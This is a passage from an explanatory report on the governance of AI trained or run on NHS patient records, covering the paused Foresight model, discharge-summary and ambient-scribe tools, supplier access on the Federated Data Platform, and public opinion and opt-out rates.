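HDR UK maintained that it was, and medConfidential reports that NHS England accepted this. The register entry gives this view some support. The project's full title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and its aims in the summary are to identify people who should be vaccinated first and to prepare for future pandemics. A model that predicts who will become seriously ill with Covid-19 also has to learn about other diseases, because they affect the risk.

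But the same entry describes "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". Its suggested uses include screening people for disease and simulating clinical trials of medicines, which have little to do with the pandemic. The BMA's Dr David Wrigley said GPs had not known anyone was using the Covid-19 data to train Foresight. RCGP chair Kamila Hawthorne was concerned that the data were "being used beyond its scope". medConfidential calls Covid-19 a fig leaf and points out that the original publicity barely mentioned it.

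The advisory group's decisions on the eight other projects show how closely it expected research to focus on Covid-19. It supported a study of how patients with atrial fibrillation used healthcare before and after the pandemic. It did not support one on detecting and managing aortic disease, because Covid-19 had been added to a wider project. It also rejected a study of statins and anticoagulants after stroke because Covid-19 was not central enough, although two members would have supported it with a clearer justification. The group supported a project on heart attacks in people with kidney disease and frailty, but wanted references to future research removed.

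By that standard, the group would probably have approved a study using Foresight to predict Covid-19 admissions, and would probably have rejected a general model for all diseases, or at least imposed conditions on it. The group never reviewed Foresight because nobody submitted it.

### Who was responsible for the data?

The consortium's agreement lists 16 universities, including King's and University College London, as data controllers and HDR UK only as the applicant. The RCGP stressed in its statement that GPs are controllers too, since the records come from their practices. According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the ICO that it was not a controller and made no decisions about access.

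medConfidential argues that HDR UK acted as one. The published rules of the centre's board say that it approves each project, approves it with conditions or turns it down. The 2026 preprint also tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK first. The email address proves little, because an organisation can handle requests without deciding what happens to the data. The board's power to refuse a project is better evidence. Even so, the board might only have been choosing between proposals within purposes that NHS England had already set.

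The ICO reportedly found that NHS England was the controller, but it is unclear how this fits with an agreement that names 16 others. The organisations may have been responsible for different stages, with NHS England supplying the data and the universities analysing them. If so, a patient who wanted to object would have had to know which of the 17 organisations to write to.

### Did the right people review it?

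The critics' strongest argument is that Foresight may not have received the extra review that NHS England's published policy promised for applications that included GP data. A professional group with members from the RCGP and the BMA was meant to carry out that review. The group had considered the consortium's programme in June 2020 and July 2021, more than two years before Foresight began. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found no sign that Foresight itself had gone to the professional group or to the Advisory Group for Data.

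The advisory group did discuss the consortium's agreement on 22 February 2024, two months after the board had approved Foresight, but medConfidential found no mention of the project in the minutes of that meeting either. The programme the group was advising on already included a national AI model, and apparently nobody raised it.

HDR UK answered that its centre had "rigorous approval processes". Members of the public helped to review projects, and one who had reviewed Foresight was quoted in the announcement. The process was also quick, taking an average of one month from proposal to decision. That speed had an obvious justification in 2020 but was harder to defend by December 2023, particularly for a project that differed so much from the studies the professional group had seen.

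According to the BMA, NHS England gave the doctors a verbal commitment to improve its processes. Ending the consortium's power to approve its own projects was a clearer admission that the arrangement no longer worked. That change does not show that every earlier project broke the rules, and medConfidential itself accepts that some, such as Covid-19 studies from 2020 that used no GP data, were probably fine.

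### Were the data personal?

The announcement said that personal information had been "stripped away". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the data anonymised, and the British Heart Foundation called it anonymous. HDR UK's register entry lists it as "De-Personalised", and NHS England describes it as de-identified.

NHS England had replaced names, NHS numbers and similar details with a code for each patient. medConfidential objected that this code still linked all of a patient's events. For example, the birth dates of a woman's three children are almost certainly unique to her. Someone who knew them could use them to find her other diagnoses, much as a birth month and an operation were used in the UK Biobank test.

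NHS England could still link the codes back to patients, so at least its own copy of the data was not anonymous. In July 2025, medConfidential said that NHS England denied any personal data were involved. By 2026, the group reported that the health department, the ICO and the researchers who wrote the preprint agreed that the data were personal.

This doesn't make the project unlawful, but it means data protection law applied. How much choice patients had is also in question. The NHS did not apply the national data opt-out to the consortium's data, relying on an exception for the pandemic. If Foresight was a general project rather than a pandemic one, that exception is much harder to justify.

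medConfidential says the researchers had no plan for proving that the trained model contained no personal data. Models trained on coded data can retain some information about patients, so a plan would have been sensible. The immediate risk was low, though, because the model stays inside the secure environment, according to the researchers' slides.

### Had anyone shown the benefits?

Most of the announcement was about what the model could do in future, such as finding high-risk groups early or helping the NHS to plan. The British Heart Foundation's chief scientific and medical officer went further, calling the model "lifesaving technology". NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, as quoted by medConfidential, says the model demonstrated "significant potential benefits".

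The preprint is more modest. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset. They had predicted direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes for patients in a test set and begun to measure the accuracy of the predictions. They had not yet asked NHS England to check the results for release. They also accept that the model would need rigorous evaluation in real clinical settings before regulators could approve it.

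medConfidential says this leaves three possibilities: the researchers had checked results that they have not produced, they had no basis for the announcement, or they broke the environment's rules by sharing unchecked results. There is a fourth. The researchers could have based their hopes on the hospital version, and Richard Dobson of King's said in the announcement that the pilot built on that work. That would justify saying that a national model might predict well. It wouldn't justify saying that this one had demonstrated anything.

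The doctors' public objections were about permission, which the project would have needed however well the model worked. The pause has also made it harder to tell whether the model is beneficial, because the researchers can't finish their tests. The public still has no checked results from a project that used the records of nearly the whole country.

### What the February 2026 Directions allow

In February 2026 the government issued new Directions that let NHS England use the pandemic GP data for studies whose participants have consented. UK Biobank, the best-known example, had trouble for years getting GP records for all its volunteers, even though they had agreed that researchers could follow their health through their records. The advisory group had discussed the plan in July and August 2025, separately from Foresight.

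medConfidential says the Directions tore up the promise to use the data only for Covid-19. That is a fair description for people who have joined one of these studies, though they did agree to take part in research. For everyone else, the Directions leave the Covid-19 limit in place.

They do not authorise Foresight, because the people whose records it used had not consented to take part in a study. The researchers could in theory train a new version on only consenting participants. But UK Biobank's half a million volunteers are less than 1% of the 57 million people cited in the announcement, and people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier and better off than average. A model trained on them would lose the coverage that was the main reason for using national data. The researchers would also have to check that each study's consent form covered training an AI model.

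According to medConfidential, HDR UK wants the rules extended to people who have not given consent. If ministers agreed, they would need new Directions, and a project like Foresight would still need approval.

### Is Foresight still paused?

The Foresight project appears to be still paused. NHS England's case study carries the notice "This research project is currently paused". medConfidential wrote in late 2026 that the project remained paused and that nobody had submitted it for approval. When the group complained in 2025, it understood that the model was in a locked folder inside NHS England's environment.

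If the ICO did accept that Foresight was Covid-19 research, the researchers could ask the Advisory Group for Data to review it on that basis. medConfidential asks why they have not. The researchers may expect the group to restrict them to Covid-19 outcomes, which would rule out most of the uses they announced, or NHS England may not have invited an application. Neither the researchers nor NHS England has publicly explained the delay.

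### Notes held by hospitals

The pause does not stop a trust from training a model on its own notes. The Covid-19 limit applied to one national collection of GP data, which does not include a trust's notes. The objections did not concern the hospital version of Foresight, which had separate approvals.

The national project might later have included notes. In the announcement published by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), Dobson described the national data as "broad but shallow" and hoped to add richer sources such as clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. Notes would also add many more indirect identifiers, and each trust can currently refuse to supply notes.

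GPs learned about Foresight from its publicity, 17 months after the board approved it, and by then the researchers had already trained the model. Hospitals use the same kind of umbrella approval that caused the trouble with Foresight. A trust that wants to fine-tune a language model on letters covered by an old approval should ask the ethics committee again and tell the clinicians who wrote the letters.

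The pause was effective because the data and the model were kept in one place. NHS England could cut off the researchers' access to both at the same time, which would have been impossible if the researchers had published the model or sent copies to other hospitals. The same control may also prevent other researchers from repeating the work. At its June 2025 meeting, the advisory group warned that the data used to train the consortium's models would not be readily available after the programme ended. A trust that trains a model on patient notes needs to decide at the start how long to keep the training set and who may use it to check the model later.

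## What rules apply when a model is tested or used on live records?

A hospital can usually rely on implied consent when it uses a language model to help treat a patient, but testing the model on the patient's notes is often a separate purpose, which that consent may not cover. If an outside company runs the model, the contract must also control what the company keeps and who can see it. Some of these tools are also medical devices, which have their own safety rules.

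### Why testing needs real notes

A developer can build a tool without training it on any patient's notes, for example by giving a commercial model careful instructions. The hospital still needs to know how the tool handles the hospital's own records. Given Mrs Ellery's notes, a model might turn "?early memory problems" into a diagnosis of dementia or leave out the missed dose. Testing the model on medical exam questions would probably not reveal either mistake, because exam questions are tidy and complete, unlike ward notes.

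Good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at another. Alex and colleagues tested EdIE-R, a rule-based program that looks for signs of disease in brain scan reports, on reports from five Scottish health boards. In their abstract for HealTAC, they report F1 scores ranging from 0.86 to 0.98 across the boards. The score was 0.92 for patients aged 70 or over but 0.78 for those under 50, whose reports tended to contain more uncertain language.

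### Stored notes, silent running and supervised use

A retrospective test runs the model on stored notes from patients who have already gone home. The team compares the model's output with labels or with what doctors wrote at the time. Mistakes can't affect anyone's care, and the team can include rare or difficult cases. But stored records are often more complete than the ones doctors worked from, because staff have since added late results and missing letters.

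In silent running, the model processes notes as staff write them, but the people treating the patient don't see its output. This shows how missing results, delays and changed templates affect the output. The team has to decide beforehand what to do if the model finds something urgent that the ward has missed.

In supervised use, a clinician sees the output, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. Only supervised use can show whether busy clinicians save time and notice the model's mistakes.

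The approvals needed depend on the purpose of the work. Research aims to produce findings that apply beyond one hospital, while a service evaluation assesses how well a hospital's existing service works.

| Test | What it usually counts as | How the hospital can satisfy confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Research, or service evaluation if it only judges a tool already in use | Explicit consent, section 251 support or anonymous information; implied consent may cover checks by the care team |
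| Silent running | Usually research, because the output does not help the patients | As for stored notes |
| Supervised use | Direct care, plus research or service evaluation if somebody studies the results | Implied consent for the care; the study needs its own justification |

Classifying a project as a service evaluation usually means it doesn't need ethics committee review, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to read the notes. Silent running, where a model processes live records but clinicians don't see its output, is easy to mistake for direct care because it uses current patients' records. The Royal Free made a similar mistake when it treated its testing of DeepMind's app as direct care.

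### A test on nine hospital stays

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective test of Imperial College Healthcare's system for drafting discharge summaries. Clinicians chose 52 hospital stays that varied in specialty, complexity, length and the patients' backgrounds. The team excluded one because its data were incomplete, used 42 to develop the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4 and kept nine for the test. The model drafted two sections of each discharge summary, the clinical summary and the plan with requested actions.

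Resident doctors then rated the drafts. They gave 88.9% of those in the test set a positive overall rating, meaning they would accept the draft as it was or with minor changes. They rated 78% of the clinical summaries accurate and 89% complete.

Because there were only nine cases, the true approval rate for similar patients could plausibly be as low as about 52%. Clinicians also picked the cases for variety, so the results don't show how the system would perform in an ordinary week. The researchers call for a larger study. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* lists the next steps as checking whether GPs find the summaries useful and developing ways to audit them.

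### Why outsiders can't easily repeat such tests

Scientists normally check a result by repeating the test. Another university can't do that with Imperial's nine cases unless it gets access to the trust's secure data environment. Even the original team may not be able to repeat a test exactly if the supplier has changed or withdrawn the model version the team used.

MIMIC, the American collection, appeals to researchers in large part because they can use it from anywhere after they complete training and sign an agreement. At least three papers at the 2026 HealTAC conference in Brighton have MIMIC in their titles, including one on summarising the discharge notes of people with high blood pressure. But MIMIC's notes come from a single hospital in Boston, where drug names, abbreviations and the organisation of care differ from the NHS's. Commercial models may also have been trained on text derived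 from MIMIC, which would raise their scores on it.

Alex and colleagues have built a British alternative for brain scan reports. Their collection, GS-BrainText, contains 8,511 reports, and experts labelled 2,431 of them for 24 kinds of disease or abnormality. The patients had joined a Scottish health study and given written consent, and the researchers planned to let others apply for controlled access. This is a good compromise between confidentiality and repeatable tests. However, the reports average 82 words, so a model that handles them well might still fail on a month of ward notes.

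Invented records would avoid the problem if they were realistic enough. Another group at the conference reported challenges in generating such records to test summarising tools. For now, the best way to repeat a test is probably for a second hospital to run the same instructions and scoring on its own notes and publish the scores.

### The discharge tool at Chelsea and Westminster

The most prominent NHS tool of this kind helps write discharge summaries. NHS England and Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust developed it together, and it runs on the Federated Data Platform. The trust has used it since August 2025, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), and NHS England plans a national rollout. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that a second trust, Central and North West London, was also using it by late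 April 2026, and that the tool uses commercial models including Claude and ChatGPT.

The clinician selects a patient, and the tool drafts most of the narrative from the notes. The clinician then checks, edits and signs the draft. NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an advisory meeting on 13 April, lists parts that clinicians still write themselves, including the explanation of medication changes. For example, a doctor would still have to record why a patient stopped taking ramipril.

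At that meeting, the trust's team reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety problems in its audits. It had no figures yet on patients' experience. These results come from the people who built the tool, and the Royal College of General Practitioners wants an independent evaluation, published in full, before a wider rollout. The National Data Guardian's office was concerned that clinicians might check drafts less carefully as they got used to the tool. The developers plan to audit samples and add controls if clinicians' review times or edits suggest unsafe use.

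The Information Commissioner's representative supported the project, arguing that clinicians who use unapproved AI tools pose a greater risk. That is a good reason to offer staff an approved tool, but it doesn't show that this tool is safe or establish how its developers may use patients' notes.

The advisory group had raised that second issue in 2025. Its September minutes, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), record members asking whether developing and validating the tool at the hospital was direct care or research. NHS England recorded that in October a member asked for those minutes to be corrected. The member explained that writing a discharge summary is direct care, but using patient data to develop, validate and re-validate the tool may not be. Patients might not expect this use of their data, which makes implied consent hard to rely on. The group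 also deleted a sentence describing this work as properly governed, because it intended to examine the governance later.

A trust's own clinicians could probably check a sample of drafts as a local audit, but giving the same notes to a supplier's developers would be much harder to justify as part of the patients' care.

The trust began using the tool before its impact assessment was finalised. Reviewers asked for a fuller assessment in July 2025, according to NHS England. Minutes from NHS England (2026) show that it was still outstanding in January 2026. In April, the platform team said it could not finalise the assessment until the tool reached the pilot stage, but by then the trust had been using the tool for eight months. A draft assessment did exist, and NHS England calls a site at this early stage an "incubator", but patients there have the same rights as patients in a pilot.

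### Where does the note go?

When a doctor uses the tool to draft Mrs Ellery's summary, software collects her notes and sends them with instructions to a language model, which returns a draft. The platform team says this happens in a secure environment in the UK. NHS England's *Contract explainer* states that Palantir must keep the data in UK data centres and that its staff and contractors abroad can't access personal data. A trust that buys a different tool needs to check its contract for the same points and ask whether the supplier passes text to another company that runs the model.

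The team also says that the models retain no patient information, but copies may remain elsewhere. A supplier may keep prompts in logs to investigate faults or misuse, and backups can preserve those logs for longer. The hospital may need to keep some drafts for its own audits. A trust should therefore set separate time limits for keeping prompts, drafts, logs and backups.

Patients would struggle to trace all this. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice* names the trust as controller and Palantir as processor, but not the companies that make the language models. Those companies may receive no data if their models run entirely inside the platform, but readers of the notice can't tell. In April 2026 the advisory group asked for a diagram of how patient data moves through the tool.

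Support engineers may be able to open a note while they fix a fault. The contract should limit this to vetted people, for a specific task and a short time, and the trust should be able to inspect a record of each access.

Palantir's contract bars the company from marketing NHS data, even in anonymised form, or using them to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. This goes further than data protection law, which does not restrict the use of anonymous information. The ban still depends on somebody checking compliance. The privacy notice says the tool does "not currently" use patients' information for learning, and starting to do so would be a new purpose that needed its own justification.

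### AI scribes

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a note or letter. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported that NHS England had published new guidance in April 2026, with input from the Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian. In July, NHS England announced a national rollout, starting with hospital appointments that don't involve an overnight stay, according to its *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

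NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited on 4 June 2026, applies the usual rules for direct care when a scribe is used for a patient's own care, so staff need not ask for explicit consent. They must tell patients at the start that they are using a scribe, though this may become unnecessary for patients who already know. If a patient refuses, the clinician can't use the scribe, but a later refusal does not undo what the scribe has already done. The national data opt-out does not apply to the use of scribes for direct care.

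The British Medical Association's policy goes further and calls for explicit consent to AI-generated records. But a patient who has waited months for an appointment may feel as unable to refuse a direct request for consent as to object to an AI scribe. A clinician who is ready to take notes without the scribe is probably a more useful safeguard than explicit consent.

Once a clinician has signed the summary, the hospital can delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to check the tool's safety and accuracy. Deletion protects the privacy of the patient and anyone else recorded, such as a relative. It also means that nobody can later check whether the patient said she took "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams. Keeping a small random sample of recordings for a fixed period would allow some checks without storing every conversation.

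A hospital buying a scribe can start with NHS England's registry of suppliers. Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* follows the registry's standards. NHS England now favours scribes built into the hospital's patient record system over separate products, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. Built-in scribes could reduce the number of companies that handle a recording, but the trust would still have to find out what the record system's supplier does with it. In *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England promises more guidance and templates through 2026 and 2027.

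### When a supplier becomes a controller

In its scribe guidance, NHS England warns that a supplier may become a joint controller, rather than just a data processor, if it decides a significant part of how and why to use the data. The hospital and the supplier would then share responsibility under data protection law. NHS England tells hospitals to make sure suppliers use each patient's data only for that patient's care.

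Suppose an AI scribe keeps dropping question marks, so that "?Parkinson's" becomes "Parkinson's" in the letter. If the hospital asks the supplier to find the fault using ten affected letters, the supplier is still acting on the hospital's instructions. It doesn't become a controller just because other customers may benefit from the repair.

Clinicians' corrections to drafts are valuable training data because they pair each mistake with the right answer. If the supplier stores every draft with its corrections and uses them to train the next version of its model, it has chosen its own purpose for the data. It is therefore a controller for that use and can't rely on the patients' implied consent.

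A contract that allows "service improvement" doesn't count as patients' consent, because they didn't sign it. Removing names from the notes first doesn't solve the problem, because the supplier would have to use the identifiable notes to remove the names. The hospital could also be at fault for letting the supplier have the notes.

### Who could see data on the Federated Data Platform?

In 2026 NHS England admitted that it had wrongly described who could see identifiable data in the National Data Integration Tenant, one of the systems it runs on the platform. NHS England collects data there and removes identifiers before using the data elsewhere. The system held a small number of datasets, such as information on cancer waiting times. Trusts run other systems on the platform, and the discharge tool works on the trusts' own data.

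The impact assessment stated that only NHS England staff could see directly identifiable data there. But according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, three Palantir engineers had administrative access. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access for particular projects. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* puts this second group at 22, of whom 19 worked for Palantir or its consortium.

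NHS England apologised for the error. It said its website had always stated that suppliers could have access for approved purposes. It also said that engineers did not routinely open patient data and that its own staff audited the engineers' activity every month. Health minister Preet Kaur Gill also apologised to MPs on 16 June, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). She said the correction had changed the description but not who had access.

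The National Data Guardian (2026) and the Information Commissioner's Office had both reviewed the inaccurate assessment, so they gave advice without knowing about the engineers' access. In an update on 28 July, the Guardian said she could not independently verify that the access was necessary, and that people quickly lose confidence when they are surprised to learn who can see their data. The admission then received wide coverage. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) implies deliberate concealment, which the published exchange does not establish.

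Palantir had already replied in May to reports that its staff had "unlimited" access. Louis Mosley, executive vice chair of Palantir UK, said the word referred to a technical permission in this one system. "It is not unlimited access to NHS patient data," he wrote. In an earlier statement quoted in Medact's *Right of Reply Responses* (2026), the company said that only its customers decide who has access, why and for how long. If so, NHS England was responsible for knowing about the engineers and describing their access correctly.

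The government has since decided to keep Palantir until March 2029, when the contract will end. The Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) calls this a missed opportunity because ministers could have let the first term run out in March 2027. Any replacement supplier would probably also need some engineers with broad permissions to maintain the system. A trust that puts notes on a supplier's platform should ask how many engineers have these permissions and check that its impact assessment states the same number.

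### When is a text tool a medical device?

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A program that only transcribes speech or finds documents normally isn't one. According to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's account of guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an AI scribe is a device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose. The next doctor may choose a treatment because of what such a summary contains or omits.

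Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, so a tool that uses no AI can still be regulated. In January 2026, doctors' representatives asked whether a platform tool for checking waiting lists was reading GPs' letters and influencing clinical decisions. According to NHS England, the team replied that the tool only looks for certain terms or documents and prompts a person to review them, without using AI to interpret the letters. That makes it less likely to be a medical device, but the answer still depends on what staff are meant to do with the result.

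The discharge tool is in Class I, the lowest-risk class of device. The manufacturer of a Class I device normally declares that it meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, without an independent check first. NHS England is the manufacturer of this tool. The platform team told the advisory group that NHS England's own regulatory staff had confirmed the classification in January 2025 and that it had discussed the matter with the MHRA. Yet in September 2025 the developers had described those discussions as ongoing. A GP on the group was particularly concerned about the low classification, because an omission from a discharge summary can affect a patient's later care.

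Medical device rules cover whether a tool is safe and works as intended. They don't permit a manufacturer to use patients' notes as evidence, so one that wants to test its tool on those notes must still comply with data protection law and the duty of confidentiality.

### The AI Airlock and the National Commission

The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to find out how to test and regulate AI devices that fit poorly into the existing rules. The platform team said in April 2026 that it was already involved and that the programme had received funding for three more years. Taking part does not mean a product has been approved.

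The rules are also changing. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group hosted by the MHRA, first met in October 2025, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025). On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations and the MHRA opened applications for the Airlock's third phase, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The main shift is from relying on one-off approval to monitoring a device for as long as hospitals use it.

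Continuous monitoring of a tool that writes summaries would require a steady supply of data from live records. Somebody would have to compare drafts with the original notes, count the errors and check whether accuracy changes when the supplier updates the model. If the manufacturer's staff did this, they would need a legal basis for reading confidential notes, possibly for years. A trust's own clinicians could instead check the samples and send the manufacturer only the error counts. That would protect patients better, but it would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

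## What uses do patients and the public accept?

In two British studies about clinical text, most participants accepted its use in research if patients knew about it and had a choice. Both studies took place before ChatGPT was released, so they provide little evidence of what people think about models that generate text. Surveys show less support for using patient data to develop AI than for using it in research generally, and less for its use by technology companies than by universities.

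### The citizens' jury in Brighton

In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the public hears evidence, questions experts and votes. Elizabeth Ford and colleagues ran one on free text, described in *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020). The organisers chose 18 people from 227 applicants who together roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and willingness to share records. Over three days, the jurors tried to anonymise a record themselves and heard seven witnesses, including a researcher who argued for sharing text and a confidentiality campaigner who argued for caution.

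The jurors then voted on the case of an invented patient, Tom, who has diabetes and later hears voices. In the case, a university wants his records and those of similar patients.

| Records requested | Release | Release only if patients can opt out | Release only if patients opt in | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data on diabetes | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Free text on diabetes | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
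| Free text on hearing voices | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

None of the jurors refused to release text, but more jurors wanted patients to be able to opt out. The votes on diabetes and mental health were identical, which is surprising because people in earlier studies had regarded mental health information as especially sensitive.

All 18 jurors supported using anonymised notes to train a program that would code other patients' records, ten of them strongly. Only seven strongly supported letting researchers read anonymised notes closely. The program they were asked about resembles MedCAT, which outputs codes. Jurors could well have voted differently if they had known that a model might write out part of a patient's letter.

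Jurors changed their minds in both directions after hearing the evidence. Before and after the jury, they said how willing they were to let researchers use their records with names and contact details removed. Twelve of the 18 changed their answer, and five of those became less willing, although the number who were unwilling fell from three to none.

The jurors wanted patients to know who uses their notes and how to opt out, and they wanted developers to keep improving de-identification. Ford and colleagues point out that these were suggestions, so it is unclear whether the jurors would have withdrawn their support if nobody had acted on them. The jurors also worried that patients who thought their notes were unsafe would tell their doctors less. Three jurors thought the information they heard favoured using free text, and none thought it favoured privacy. The jury did not consider commercial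 use.

### Would patients donate their notes?

Fitzpatrick's focus groups on a donated collection of notes met online in March 2022. The 61 participants were 24 patients and members of the public, 10 clinicians, 14 people from information governance or ethics committees, and 13 language-processing researchers. Each group heard a short presentation before its discussion.

Of the 17 patients and members of the public who stated a view before the discussion, 13 were comfortable donating their own data and three were uncomfortable. Four of the five researchers who answered were unsure. They knew the technology best, but the sample is tiny. The team published no figures from after the discussion, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed anyone's willingness. The patients also had to know something about research on health text already, so they were probably more interested in it than most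 people.

Participants wanted a clear purpose, secure storage and an independent oversight committee with lay members. Some suggested showing donors an invented letter before and after de-identification. Patients liked the idea of choosing which parts of their record to donate, but the governance group warned that nobody could reliably keep a promise to leave out sensitive information.

All the groups accepted access for NHS and university researchers. Patients generally opposed access for technology and drug companies, while the other groups were more open to it if companies met the collection's standards. Participants were also wary of charities, because many campaign for a cause and face less regulation. They thought insurers, lawyers and government bodies were unsuitable.

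### Surveys on AI and companies

Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 people across the UK in May 2026. Only 35% supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research and 43% for planning services. Some of the others may have been neutral or unsure rather than opposed.

In the survey, 47% of respondents supported the NHS working with research organisations, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. The first two figures had each fallen by six percentage points since the previous survey in February and March. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that NHS England's research in 2024 found a similar order of trust, with the NHS first, medical charities and universities next, and companies last.

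The wording of a question can greatly change the result. In the tracker's headline figure, 89% of people are comfortable with the use of their own data, but this appears to include the 49% who said it depended on the situation. A campaigner could report the same answers as 40% unconditional support. The question the jurors answered twice began with an assurance that researchers would not see names or addresses, and it did not mention companies or AI.

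People's answers depend on how the use of their data is described. According to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), almost half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral account of the current rules. medConfidential campaigns for stronger opt-outs, and people would disagree about what a neutral account should include. The group also dismisses parts of the government's public engagement in 2024 and 2025 as "little more than push polls", surveys that steer people towards an answer.

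Answers from longer discussions should depend less on how questions are worded, though the organisers still choose the question and the witnesses. In 2024 the government commissioned a national series of these discussions, and the third phase covered what choices people should have about their data. NHS England's report on that phase, *Cohort 3* (2025), accepts that the current opt-outs can be confusing and may not work as people expect.

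### How many people opt out?

In July 2026 the national data opt-out rate was 5.69%, according to the House of Lords Library. That is about 3.6 million of the roughly 64 million people registered with a GP in England. Such figures come from NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard*, which leaves out people who have died.

Many more people think they have opted out than actually have. In the May survey 27% said they had, but the recorded rate was 5.62%. The survey covered the whole UK and the opt-out exists only in England, but that can't explain such a large gap. Understanding Patient Data found that people who said they had opted out were more supportive than average of using data for digital tools, and concluded that opting out reflects caution and a wish for control more than outright opposition. About four in five of those people had probably not opted out, so their answers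 are weak evidence about those who had, though the conclusion may be true.

People's statements about what they will do are no more reliable. *Almost half of adults will opt out of sharing health data* (July 2023), from the campaign group Foxglove, forecast what would happen if Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform. Palantir won, and about 20,000 people, less than 0.04% of England's population, opted out around the time of the announcement.

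Opt-outs rose most in 2021, when the NHS was preparing a new national collection of GP records for planning and research. About 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. Many of them used the wrong form. medConfidential reports that national opt-outs more than doubled, while the separate GP opt-out, which would have kept their records out of the collection, rose by only about a quarter.

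### Did mistrust of Palantir cause the 2026 rise?

About another 60,000 people opted out in the four months to August 2026, according to a letter by James Frith, the health innovation minister. A Commons committee published the letter on 2 September as *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026). Frith attributed the rise to increased media interest, and he was worried about the effect that mistrust of Palantir "could have" on people's willingness to share data. News coverage, such as *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026), went further than the letter and presented it as an admission that Palantir was driving people away.

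Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. The opt-out rate was 5.40% in November 2024, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, and 5.62% at the end of May 2026. That is roughly 30,000 more people every four months, or half of the rise Frith reported. This estimate is rough because medConfidential's figures for 2025 range from 5.36% to 5.6%.

The timing fits the Palantir explanation fairly well. The opt-out rate rose by 0.07 percentage points, or about 45,000 people, between the end of May and late July, so most of the increase seems to have come in those two months. In June a minister apologised to MPs for NHS England's mistake about who could see data on the platform, as Digital Health reported, and the Not With My NHS Data campaign was under way. The sale listings for UK Biobank data had appeared in April. But MPs were also debating the single patient record in June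 and July, which could have prompted some people to opt out.

In the May survey, 41% of the people who remembered news about Palantir said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it did not. For news about UK Biobank and the single patient record, slightly more people said it had no such effect than said it did. However, 43% said the UK Biobank stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, even though the main UK Biobank news that spring was that its data had leaked. Some respondents may therefore have been giving their general opinion of data sharing, so these answers should be treated with some caution.

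Opting out does not remove a patient's data from the platform. The National Data Guardian explained in June that the opt-out does not apply there because the NHS currently uses the platform only to support care. Anyone who opted out because of Palantir withdrew their records from research but left them on the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a more direct measure of opposition in September: 44,000 formal objections to the platform under data protection law.

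Mistrust of Palantir probably explains part of the rise in opt-outs, but nobody knows how much, because the published figures don't record people's reasons. NHS England could find out by asking a sample of those who opt out why they did so.

### Do patients have a duty to share their notes?

Patients benefit from what doctors learned by studying earlier patients, so it seems fair that they should help later patients in turn if the burden on them is small. *The Potential of Research Drawing on Clinical Free Text to Bring Benefits*, a 2021 review, supports this argument by collecting British studies of clinical text and describing the benefits patients could expect from them. But expected benefits are a weaker basis for a duty than benefits patients have already received.

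The main objection is that notes contain people's accounts of their lives, which they gave to get treatment. Mrs Ellery told the hospital that she had stopped taking ramipril and hadn't liked to tell her GP. If she had expected a model to train on this, she might have kept quiet, and her care would have suffered. A member of Fitzpatrick's patient group said, "I don't want to be a passive recipient of this whole data process".

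Supporters of a duty can reply that a researcher who studies de-identified notes in a secure environment learns nothing about Mrs Ellery as a person. That is convincing for a program that counts stopped drugs, but much less so for a model that might reproduce her words and that other hospitals or companies can use.

An opt-out is a compromise between duty and control, but it respects people's choices only if they know about it. In the May survey, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure. medConfidential argues that researchers should use only "the data of those who want it used". Taken literally, that would mean asking everyone and excluding those who never reply.

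### Does opting out bias research?

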